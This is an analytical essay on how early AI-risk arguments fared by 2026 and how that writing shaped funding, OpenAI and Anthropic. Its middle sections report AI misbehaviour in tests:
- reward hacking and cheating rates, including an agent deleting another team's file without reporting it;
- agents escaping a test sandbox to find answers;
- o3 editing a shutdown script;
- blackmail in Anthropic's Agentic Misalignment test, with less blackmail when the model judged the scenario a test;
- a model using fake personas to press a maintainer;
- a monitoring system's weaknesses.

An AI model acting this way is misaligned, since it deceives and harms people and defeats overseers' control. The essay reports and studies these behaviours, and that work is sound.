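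Most of the classic claims are about superintelligence, so evidence from weaker systems can't refute them. But the books and essays also described how people would build a superintelligence and how it would behave as it became more capable, and by late 2026 there was plenty of evidence about both.

### Instructions taken too literally

Yudkowsky worked out the genie problem in unusual detail in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). Your mother is trapped in a burning building, and you have an Outcome Pump, a device that resets time until a chosen outcome occurs. It doesn't accept English, so you hold up her photo and specify that her body should get as far as possible from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her into the air. If you forbid explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky concludes that a safe wish would have to contain an entire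 human morality, because the device may sacrifice anything you leave out. In a 2017 talk, Soares made a similar point using Disney's *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse tells an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He called this "pretty realistic" as a fictional depiction of AI.

Language models, however, give sensible advice on getting an elderly parent out of a burning house without being told that the parent should survive. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) argued that this should make MIRI somewhat more hopeful. In his reading, MIRI had expected two separate difficulties: writing down a function that scores outcomes roughly as an ordinary person would, which it called the value identification problem, and making an AI pursue the outcomes with high scores. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, seemed to Barnett to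 be well on the way to solving the first, because a programmer could ask it whether an outcome was good and get an answer nearly as sound as the average person's. He didn't argue that GPT-4 cared about anyone. He also denied that MIRI had expected a superintelligence to misunderstand human values, although other critics had accused MIRI of that.

Yudkowsky replied mainly to an accusation that Barnett had said he wasn't making. He wrote that he had never, since 1996, thought a superintelligence would struggle to predict what people approve of. He said the hard part was getting a goal into the machine's preferences, and that complex human values made this harder because there was more to get in. He compared progress in prediction to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which don't bring anyone much closer to building one. In May 2024 he added a note above the 2007 story saying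 that its example is "not about an Artificial Intelligence literally at all".

The early texts partly support both sides. MIRI's technical agenda of 2017, which Barnett quotes at length, warns that a system clever enough to work out the intended goals must also be built to pursue them. That is Yudkowsky's position, published six years before GPT-4. But the agenda also calls it "implausible if not impossible" to write out people's intentions in a form machines can read, even for simple tasks. And when MIRI's Rob Bensinger wrote in 2013 that the genie "knows, but doesn't care", he was describing a genie that followed the exact code its programmer had written, and no programmer knew how to write friendliness in code. So MIRI did not predict that machines would be too dim to understand people, but it did see translating human wishes into something a machine could use as a serious obstacle, and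 language models have removed much of that obstacle.

People also dispute how much this helps with alignment. One critic of Barnett pointed out that a short program could always have phoned a random stranger to ask what is good, and nobody would call that progress. Others answered that a stranger is slow and knows nothing about the decision, whereas developers can build a language model into the system whose plans it judges. A more technical objection, which is harder to answer, is that as models improve, every goal becomes easier to express in terms of what they know, including goals nobody wants. The important question is then whether training leads to the intended goal more readily than to its rivals, and a chatbot's sensible answers don't settle it.

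Barnett later admitted that he had worded the essay carelessly, and he restated his point more simply. Around 2015, many people who thought about AI safety expected someone to give a general AI a single goal, which it would follow literally, with disastrous results in unforeseen cases. Current language models usually do what their users mean. One reviewer of the essay agreed that the whole community had changed its mind between about 2007 and 2023, and thought some members had conveniently forgotten this.

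Whatever MIRI meant, someone who knew the argument from a retold paperclip story would have expected literal-minded machines. Even insiders got the order of events wrong. In 2010 Yudkowsky praised another person's remark that controlling Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". Bensinger has since acknowledged that neither of them predicted such good language skills so early. If machines had learned English just before superintelligence, it would have been too late to use that understanding to make them safe. Instead, researchers have had years to work with systems that understand ordinary requests. By 2025 the idea of AI as a literal-minded genie had largely disappeared from the main popular works.

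### Hand-written goals and sealed machines

Many of the genie stories assumed that a small team would build the machine by writing a "seed AI", a compact program that had an explicit goal and would grow by rewriting its own code. Bensinger warned that everything the grown superintelligence did would still stem from the programmer's imperfect understanding of human values. Barnett recalls that people often imagined the goal as a mathematical function in a programming language such as Python.

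Developers now train very large neural networks instead, first on vast amounts of human writing and then on examples and rewards. These networks have no line of code that holds the goal, so readers in 2015 who pictured the catastrophe as a bug in that line were worrying about something that doesn't exist. The change also weakened one reason for concern. Soares has conceded that a mathematically simple seed AI might have found people completely foreign because it had seen little of humanity, and that this doesn't apply to language models. But an engineer could at least have read the seed AI's goal, and nobody can yet reliably read a trained network's, as Yudkowsky and Soares stressed in 2025.

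Some of the older writing anticipated trained systems. In *Magical Categories*, a 2008 essay, Yudkowsky attacked a proposal to make a machine want human happiness by training it to recognize signs of happiness, such as smiles. He argued that the machine might learn a category that also included tiny molecular smiley faces. The essay is much less famous than the paperclip factory, but it is closer to how developers now build AI.

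The stories also tended to isolate the AI. Bostrom's research team tests its system in a closed environment, Tegmark's Omega Team keeps Prometheus offline, and Urban's engineers doom everyone by giving their AI one hour of internet access. Companies instead connected their models to the internet on purpose and offered them to the public, so no system had to persuade a guard to let it out. By November 2026, AI agents were pervasive in fields from scientific research to finance and engineering, according to *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026).

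Mass use produced a long series of small, public failures, which the stories had left out. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 reports of misbehaving AI agents, collected from two discussion forums and from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. An AI classifier sorted the reports, and the largest category, at 43 percent, is "overeagerness". About 41 percent of the incidents did no real damage, while 121 of them, or 3.4 percent, did severe or irreversible harm. Nobody has verified the reports, and they can't show how often agents go wrong because nobody knows how many sessions passed without incident. Still, people were complaining publicly about faults for years, whereas in the sealed-machine stories the public learns of a fault only when it is too late.

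Companies still isolate new models in closed environments for testing, and in July 2026 one of these environments failed. According to a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), OpenAI's agents broke out and hacked Hugging Face to find the answers to a cybersecurity test. These agents got out without permission, and only to improve their score, whereas Bostrom had imagined an AI that behaves perfectly until its makers let it out.

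### The speed of takeoff

Some of the closest scrutiny of *Superintelligence* came from Bostrom's own institute. Adamczewski (2019), in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, identified three features of the book's case: alignment as the source of the danger, a sharp jump in AI's abilities, and the conclusion that an existential catastrophe is likely. The jump is essential to the rest because, according to Adamczewski's summary, it would let a single system gain a decisive strategic advantage and would prevent people from solving alignment by trial and error. Grace and Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, later argued that misaligned systems could take control of the future from humans even if progress is gradual. Other writers proposed dangers unrelated to alignment.

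Ben Garfinkel, another researcher at the institute, examined the classic arguments in a podcast interview (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, 2020). He mainly criticised the "brain in a box" picture, in which AI stays narrow until one project suddenly produces a single, very general mind. He argued, as Collier did later, that if progress were smoother, problems such as deception would show up first in weaker systems. He still thought AI risk deserved work, but he considered the classic arguments much shakier than their influence suggested.

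Some readers of Adamczewski's piece objected that a new argument doesn't refute an old one, and that the shift might be mostly one of emphasis. They were logically right, but the shift changes what researchers can do, because only a sudden jump in AI capabilities would force them to solve alignment in theory beforehand.

Measurements so far show fast and accelerating progress, but nothing close to a jump within hours. The evaluation group METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR earlier estimated that this length doubled every seven months. According to *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's updated figures for 2026, it now grows about tenfold a year, doubling about every three and a half months. The research group Epoch AI, in *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, found strong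 evidence of a speed-up since 2023 in three of four measures. It linked this to "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models brought a one-off improvement and have since advanced two to three times as fast as other models.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave direct evidence about the feedback loop in Bostrom's argument, in which AI speeds up the development of AI. METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. On an index that combines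 many benchmarks, the estimate was 1.9 times, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR guessed that AI itself was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible for it.

These figures allow a rough comparison with Bostrom's crossover point, after which a system supplies most of the effort that goes into improving it. If the old rate of progress is 1 and the new rate is 1.9, AI accounts for 80 percent of the extra 0.9:

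0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and 0.72 ÷ 1.9 ≈ 38 percent of current progress

At METR's upper figure of 3 times, the share would be 53 percent. If improvement has become neither easier nor harder, Anthropic was probably short of the crossover in October 2026, but not by much. The calculation is crude because it adds human and AI effort as if they were independent, when in practice people direct the AI. METR also found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life".

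METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold for automated research. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders have to take much of this on trust, because METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

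A reader of Urban's essay would have expected a machine to reach human level at a definite moment and far surpass people the same day. Instead, AI overtook people at some tasks years before others, so it is hard to say when a takeoff would begin or whether one already has. This is strong evidence against Urban's account of how AI develops. It is weaker evidence against Bostrom, who didn't rule out a slow takeoff, and it doesn't rule out much faster progress later if AI can do AI research without people.

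### Cheating on objectives

The old warning that a machine might satisfy its objective in a way its makers never wanted has held up much better. Researchers call this reward hacking, where an agent finds a shortcut that passes the check without doing the job properly. Some of the most recent rates come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the AI security company launched in December 2026. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that each model works through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of every variant. Gray Swan counts it as cheating if the agent tampers with the scorer, reaches the goal in a way that undermines it, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using,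 and finished without reporting it.

| Model | Developer | Average share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are also the strongest public models, so cheating doesn't simply increase with ability. But a low score may mean either that the developer trained the model to do honest work or that the model cheats in ways Gray Swan's scorers don't catch. Bostrom's worry about good behaviour in tests applies here on a smaller scale.

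Telling AI models not to cheat reduces cheating but doesn't eliminate it. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three different prompts and audited all 1,518 runs. Without any warning, 37 percent of the passes involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution or reading the answer from the test's own files. Excluding those passes lowered the average pass rate from 41.5 to 26.1 percent. The strictest prompt, which listed the forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the tendency to cheat from 33 to 8.5 percent. Eight models still cheated, and four cheated more under a warning than without one.

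Vague wording can't explain these last results. A model can be given a clear prohibition and still break it, as Yudkowsky's distinction between knowing and caring would predict. But most of the cheating stopped when someone asked the models to stop, and a genie that cared only about its coded goal would have continued.

Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments on how cheating spreads between agents, using six leading models and 20,111 agents. When Vaid told agents that work would count as accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 percent cheated too. Rejection did little to deter cheating, as 34 percent cheated even after an AI reviewer had turned the cheat down. Cheating also carried over to new tasks. On a new problem with no record of earlier work, 70 percent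 of agents that had once seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that hadn't.

One objection is that such experiments invite the behaviour they measure. To test this in a more ordinary setting, the software engineer Daine Mawer planted an approved test hack in a code project and ran Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, on it 200 times (*Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, 2026). Claude Code never copied or removed the hack. Mawer attributes Vaid's result to the rule that anything passing the tests is accepted. Mawer tested only one agent in one project, and zero cases in 200 runs is compatible with a true copying rate of up to about 1.5 percent. But the two results are consistent if agents cheat mostly when the setting indicates that only passing the check matters. Vaid's rule is also less artificial than it looks, because many companies accept whatever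 passes their tests.

Training also uses such checks, on a huge scale. According to InternetUA, Anthropic reported in August 2026 that models which had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. None of the popular books had emphasised the danger that a petty shortcut could change how a system behaves elsewhere.

### Deception and resistance to shutdown

Russell argued that a robot told to fetch coffee would have a reason to avoid being switched off, and in 2025 several groups tested whether real models behave this way. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models simple maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down if they asked for the next one. OpenAI's o3 sometimes edited the shutdown script to keep going, and did so in 7 of 100 runs even when told to allow the shutdown. Senthooran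 Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, two researchers at Google DeepMind, suspected that the models were confused about which instruction came first. When they stated clearly that shutdown took priority over finishing the problems, the resistance disappeared. The result therefore looks more like confusion about priorities than a wish to survive. It is still a useful warning, because people who instruct AI agents are often unclear about priorities.

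In *Agentic Misalignment*, published in June 2025, Anthropic had sixteen models from several companies each handle the email of a fictional firm. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 96 percent of runs. Critics said that the scenario left the model few other options and practically gave it the blackmail material.

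In another version of the test, Anthropic sorted the runs by what Claude Opus 4 had written about its situation. The model blackmailed the executive in 55 percent of the runs in which it concluded that the scenario was real, and in 6.5 percent of those in which it concluded that it was a test. This suggests that the model wasn't just playing along with what it knew to be a test. It also means that a model that can recognize a test and behaves better in one may look safer than it is, even without the long-term plotting in the stories.

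The 2026 tests were more realistic. During an exercise by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 posed as invented people and pressed the maintainer of a real GitHub project to accept harmful code. Bot Mutiny, which relies on Anthropic's account of the incident, adds that the institute found no evidence of real-world harm. It also describes a three-week exercise in which METR and Redwood Research, a group that works on controlling untrustworthy AI, found weaknesses in the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents. OpenAI told them it had patched the ones that affected live systems.

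None of this shows that AI systems generally seek power, which is the claim that connects misbehaviour to catastrophe. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a philosophical review of the main arguments, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini present that claim as true only under certain assumptions. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne think it is an open question exactly how strong the instrumental convergence argument is. They compare AI systems to states, which seek power but don't necessarily wipe out every rival, partly because states may care at least a little about people elsewhere. Even a power-seeking AI might therefore stop well short of causing extinction. Bostrom would presumably reply that a state's restraint comes from human beings, and that nobody should assume a machine shares it.

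The experiments fit Bostrom's picture of the agent rather poorly. An agent with one fixed final goal should behave much the same way whenever the same means serve that goal. But the agents in Vaid's experiments cheated at very different rates depending on what they had seen a teammate do. A clearer sentence ended the resistance to shutdown, and a stern prompt stopped most of the cheating on the cybersecurity tasks. Today's systems seem to have many shallow tendencies that depend on the situation. That makes them easier to correct than the paperclip maximizer, but it also makes their behavior elsewhere harder to predict from a test.

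## What documents show about endorsements, money and new companies

Some of the first people to act on these arguments were rich or famous, and their reactions are easier to trace than those of ordinary readers. Their posts are dated, the grants they funded have published terms, and Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made many of the founders' private emails public. These records are good evidence of what happened and in what order, but weaker evidence of motive, because people writing to a possible partner or testifying before a jury usually want something from their audience.

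### The endorsements of 2014 and 2015

The first celebrity warning appeared in May 2014, two months before *Superintelligence*. While the film *Transcendence* was in cinemas, Hawking published *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence* in the *Independent* with Russell, Tegmark and the physicist Frank Wilczek. They wrote that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction would be a mistake, and "potentially our worst mistake in history". They argued that AI's effects depend in the short term on who controls it, and in the long term on whether anyone can control it at all. They complained that hardly anyone did serious research on this outside the four non-profit institutes they listed.

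The authors had ties to those institutes. According to *Complacency in the face of AI risk*, published by Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), Hawking, Russell and Tegmark were all advisers to the centre. Tegmark had also just helped to found another of the institutes, the Future of Life Institute (FLI). The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom (2014) guessed that Tegmark had written the article, because it closely resembled an earlier text by Tegmark. If he was right, Hawking mainly contributed his fame to an argument that other people had prepared.

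Musk recommended Bostrom's book on 3 August 2014, in a post that called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Pasick (2014) reported in *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* that he added the same day that humanity might be just "the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", a boot loader being the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. In October he compared building AI to summoning a demon. He also called for regulation and said that HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, would be "like a puppy dog" beside what was possible, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over?*. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk* reported that before the August post he had already invested in Vicarious, a company trying to build software with human-level vision, language and movement.

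Insiders have disagreed about which of these warnings mattered. Yudkowsky later wrote that Musk's post and his remark about the demon had broken the silence about advanced AI, and that Hawking's careful article had not. Someone who worked at MIRI in 2014 agreed, saying the article had "a negligible impact" and Musk a huge one. Another participant in the discussion replied that Musk was reacting to *Superintelligence*, a hedged academic book. On that view, the episode supports respectable writing over bluntness. The MIRI employee accepted that the book had been extremely important, but thought its contents were very strange despite the academic tone.

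These are recollections from a later dispute about how bluntly people should talk, so both sides had a reason to read the events their way. "Negligible" is too strong for the public attention, because The Daily Dot complained at the time about viral headlines that twisted Hawking's "worst mistake" sentence to mean that AI itself was the mistake. On money and commitments, the records point more to Musk than to the article. But the article and the money are hard to separate completely, because Tegmark's institute, which the article introduced to the *Independent*'s readers, received Musk's donation eight months later.

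On 28 January 2015, a Reddit user asked Bill Gates how much of an existential threat machine superintelligence would be. Gates expected that machines would first do many jobs without being superintelligent, and would become a concern a few decades later. He agreed with Musk and didn't understand "why some people are not concerned", according to Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking*. That spring, he and Musk discussed the subject with Robin Li, head of the Chinese company Baidu, and Gates said he would highly recommend Bostrom's book. Musk compared AI to nuclear research, in which releasing energy is easy and containing it is hard. He wanted "vastly more effort" to go into safety than into advancing AI, according to CSER's *Bill Gates and Elon Musk on the "Huge Challenge" of Artifical Intelligence* (2015). Musk co-founded a company to advance AI later that year.

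Gates cited Musk, Musk cited Bostrom, and Musk and three of the *Independent* article's authors advised the same centre. A reader who counted the famous names would therefore have overestimated how many people had reached the conclusion independently. The endorsements still changed the objection that sceptics raised. In *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a post on his blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander recalled that around 2007 people had told him to come back when anyone but "random Internet crackpots" believed in the danger. After Gates, Hawking and Musk had spoken up, sceptics said instead that no real experts in AI believed in it.

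### Musk's $10 million and the first research grants

FLI had begun to collect experts' names as well. In January 2015 it held a conference in Puerto Rico, with support from CSER, and circulated an open letter calling for research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial", so that they do what people want. The letter did not mention extinction, which probably made it easier for AI researchers with very different views to sign. CSER (2015) noted that Musk attended the conference. On 15 January he announced a $10 million gift to FLI for a worldwide research programme. He gave the letter as his reason, saying in Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) that leading AI researchers were saying safety was important and that he agreed with them.

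The $10 million gift was very large for the field at the time. MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute each had an annual budget of about $1 million, according to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), so the gift could have funded both for five years.

The best account of how FLI spent Musk's money is *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), published by a second donor, Open Philanthropy, which had close ties to effective altruism. Open Philanthropy had named AI as a priority in March 2015 and followed the competition from the inside. FLI planned to give out about $6 million in the first round. Nearly 300 teams and individuals applied, and 37 projects won. Musk required FLI to spread his money evenly over three years, at $2 million a year, which made it almost impossible to use the whole budget if any winning project lasted less than three years. Open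 Philanthropy added $1,186,000 to fund good proposals that would otherwise have missed out. This brought the round to about $7.2 million, or a little over $190,000 per project.

Russell, Owain Evans and Paul Christiano led projects on how an AI system could learn what people value. Others worked on systems that explain their decisions, on the economic effects of AI and on keeping autonomous weapons under human control. MIRI received money for work on aligning superintelligent systems. The Future of Humanity Institute and CSER shared £1 million for a joint programme. According to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015), the programme would make the Oxford institute the largest in the world working on the long-term prospect of machines smarter than people.

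Open Philanthropy praised FLI's grants as the first set aimed at mainstream academic work on AI safety, but it had some reservations. FLI had told finalists that proposals below $100,000 stood a better chance, and several strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew between rounds. Open Philanthropy suspected that this was partly why the winners included so little deep learning, the training of large neural networks that now underlies all the leading AI systems. It also thought it fairly likely that some of the projects would have found money elsewhere, but was unsure whether most would have.

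Musk's gift is the most direct link in the record between popular writing and research. He publicly recommended Bostrom's book in August and paid for research on its subject in January. It is unclear whether he would have given the money without reading it, since he was already investing in AI companies and advising CSER. But the competition depended on his gift, and no other donor had offered anything comparable.

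The same documents show how few people were involved. Muehlhauser, MIRI's former director, had moved to GiveWell, which then housed Open Philanthropy. Soares, his successor at MIRI, lived in a shared house with two GiveWell analysts. Dario Amodei, then a young AI researcher, was one of the advisers who judged the first-round proposals for Open Philanthropy.

### How OpenAI started

Amodei's name also appears under two blog posts by Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, from early 2015, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen but less likely to kill everyone. He recommended *Superintelligence* as the best thing he had seen on the topic and repeated its central point with his own example, writing that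 people wash their hands because they don't want bacteria to get in the way of their plans, not out of ill will.

In his second post, *Machine intelligence, part 2*, Altman called for government regulation. He proposed that companies periodically show regulators what their systems can do, and that beyond a certain point they develop AI only on computers cut off from any network. He also wanted public money for safety research. Ideally, he wrote, regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", because what happened with the first superhuman system seemed very important. At the end, he thanked several people for reading drafts, including Muehlhauser, Open Philanthropy's Holden Karnofsky and "especially" Amodei.

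On 25 May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about "whether it's possible to stop humanity from developing AI" and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". In that case, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first, and he suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". Musk replied that this was probably worth a conversation. The exchange opens *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of emails from the court case and OpenAI's own publications.

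Altman reasoned that nobody can stop superintelligence from being built, and that whoever builds it first will have enormous influence over the future, which is close to Bostrom's idea of a decisive strategic advantage. Anyone who accepts both premises and trusts themselves more than Google has a reason to start a competing project. Bostrom had warned in the book that competition would tempt projects to neglect safety, so Altman was using one part of Bostrom's argument to justify the competition that another part warned about.

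In June 2015 Sam Altman proposed a mission to build the first general AI and use it "for individual empowerment", with safety as a "first-class requirement". A board of five would decide how to use the technology for the good of the world, and he suggested himself, Musk, Gates and the technology billionaires Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. He had also been planning a public letter on regulation, but suggested delaying it until the new laboratory was under way. In November he promised bylaws requiring board approval before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity.

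The danger was also a selling point. OpenAI launched on 11 December 2015. Musk had written beforehand that the whole purpose of the announcement was to attract top talent, and he insisted on a figure of $1 billion in commitments because $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. On launch day, Altman heard that Google's AI company DeepMind was about to make his new employees huge counter-offers. He reported that the employees felt confident because DeepMind didn't have "do the right thing" on its side. The founders raised everyone's salary by $100,000 anyway.

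Six days after OpenAI's launch, Alexander attacked its plan in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). He imagined a world that tries to stop any one country from monopolising nuclear weapons by sending every household instructions for a cheap bomb, and is soon destroyed. An acquaintance of Musk's sent him the essay in early January 2016, and Musk forwarded it to his co-founders. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, replied within the hour. He agreed that in a fast takeoff, openness would help an unscrupulous group with a lot of hardware to build an unsafe AI, and concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to its goal. He wrote that "open" meant everyone should benefit, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing was good for recruitment until then, and Musk replied, "Yup."

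So the founders knew the arguments in some detail, and a blog post could reach them within weeks. But the 2015 emails in the compilation do not mention Bostrom, and the recurring worry is about particular competitors. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news, given its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* reports that in a later message, Sutskever and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman recalled Musk's fear that DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, could create an "AGI dictatorship". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly any intellectual task as well as a person.) Musk's fear was about who would control AGI, whereas Bostrom worried mainly that nobody would.

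Musk told the story differently in court in April 2026. He testified that "the reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'speciesist'", meaning that Page, Google's co-founder, thought Musk unfairly favoured humans over digital life. Musk said he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page had replied that this would be fine as long as AI survived (Emirates 24/7, *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*). Musk also told the jury that AI "could kill us all" and that he wanted an outcome like *Star Trek*, not *Terminator* (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*).

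There are good reasons to discount this account. Musk placed the quarrel with Page in 2015, months after he had begun warning the public, and the emails show Altman proposing the project. Musk was also seeking more than $150 billion in damages, claiming that OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose, so he stood to gain from describing that purpose as the survival of humanity. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that under questioning he argued that only people with no interest in profit could keep AI from killing everyone, then had to admit that his own AI company, xAI, was for-profit. OpenAI's lawyers said that he had lost a power struggle and was suing out of "sour grapes".

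After three weeks of testimony, a nine-person advisory jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its verdict on 18 May 2026, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The court therefore never decided who was right. The judge had warned the lawyers not to get sidetracked by the dangers of AI. Russell, who had signed the *Independent* article with Hawking twelve years earlier, testified that the "winner-take-all" struggle over AI was itself a threat to humanity, the Jamaica Gleaner (2026) reported.

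### Whether the companies would have come anyway

Altman himself has credited the writing. In February 2023 he posted that, in his opinion, Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He wrote that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind find funding, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have enjoyed saying this about someone who wants such companies shut down, but it fits his own posts from 2015, and he had no obvious financial reason to invent it.

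The case against the influence of *Superintelligence* is that companies had commercial reasons to invest in AI without it. DeepMind was founded in 2010, and Google bought it in January 2014, half a year before the book came out. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), evidence submitted before the trial described Altman and Musk as reacting to the profit-driven AI work of Google and Facebook. Companies were also already bidding for researchers. In the emails, Brockman reports that Facebook's AI laboratory had offered one of OpenAI's founding researchers about $1.25 million a year and was paying another man $800,000.

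Altman's interest in AI also had other sources. In the comments on *The inordinately slow spread of good AGI conversations in ML*, which discusses why AI researchers so rarely talked about the danger, one participant's main reasons for OpenAI's existence included Musk's fear of Hassabis and the fact that Altman "was already interested in doing cool stuff with AI" regardless of the risks. The same discussion quotes an exchange in which someone asks whether people at OpenAI commonly talked about existential risk and is told that they did not. Employees apparently did not join for the reasons the founders gave for starting the company.

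The evidence makes it very likely that a commercial race in AI would have happened without the popular writing, but it is less clear that it would have started as early or involved the same companies. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 pushed its larger competitors to follow, and both of the men who set up OpenAI had publicly recommended Bostrom's book beforehand. Without OpenAI, someone else might have released a similar product a year or two later, or Google might have kept its language models mostly to itself for longer.

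The link is stronger for Anthropic. Amodei joined OpenAI in 2016, led its research, and left at the end of 2020. The next year he founded Anthropic with his sister Daniela and several other former colleagues, who wanted a company that put more weight on safety. Jaan Tallinn, a former Skype engineer who had co-founded CSER and FLI, led its first large investment round. He has said that Yudkowsky's essays first persuaded him of the danger from AI. It is hard to imagine Anthropic without the earlier writing, though its founders were able researchers who would probably have built powerful AI somewhere.

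Anthropic's defenders think it made the world safer because a careful company at the front of the field can set standards and influence laws. Critics answer that it added another fast competitor to the AI race. OpenAI and Anthropic both began with the belief that a dangerous technology was coming anyway and that better people should build it. Each new company that reasons this way makes it more likely that the technology will be built whatever the others do.

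### Statements, a lawsuit and the developers' own essays

Open letters returned in 2023, when AI companies were worth far more and signing could cost their leaders more. FLI's letter of March 2023 asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Musk signed it the same month he incorporated xAI, and no leading company paused. In May, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Unlike FLI's letter, it proposed no measures. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all signed it. Signing didn't require them to change anything their companies did, so their signatures are weak evidence of how they would act.

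In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning about the "risk of extinction from AI" in a speech to the European Parliament. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) note this in a critical review of the academic literature on AI risk. CAIS later helped draft SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety testing and made large AI companies liable for catastrophic harm. The governor vetoed it in 2024.

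Bareis and colleagues think this influence has been bad for policy. Like Dihal, they want more attention to present problems, and they count the power of large companies among these. Their stronger evidence is von der Leyen's speech, which is a direct borrowing. They also claim that the investor Marc Andreessen's ties to Vice President Vance helped move AI risk to the centre of American policy. This claim is much weaker, because Andreessen has publicly ridiculed the idea that AI will kill everyone.

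In October 2025 FLI organised a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in AI, as well as Prince Harry and the right-wing commentator Steve Bannon. The call attracted a wider range of celebrities than the one-sentence statement of 2023. The heads of the leading AI companies, who could have carried out the call, had signed the 2023 statement but did not sign this one.

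By then, company heads had started to publish long essays of their own. Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) is mostly about benefits, such as fitting 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five or ten. *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) is about the dangers, including AI systems that escape control and dictators who use AI. A developer's warning is unusual evidence. Amodei has seen systems that outsiders have not, and admitting that his product could be catastrophic seems to go against his interests. But he is also telling investors that the product is powerful and governments that his company is responsible to deal with.

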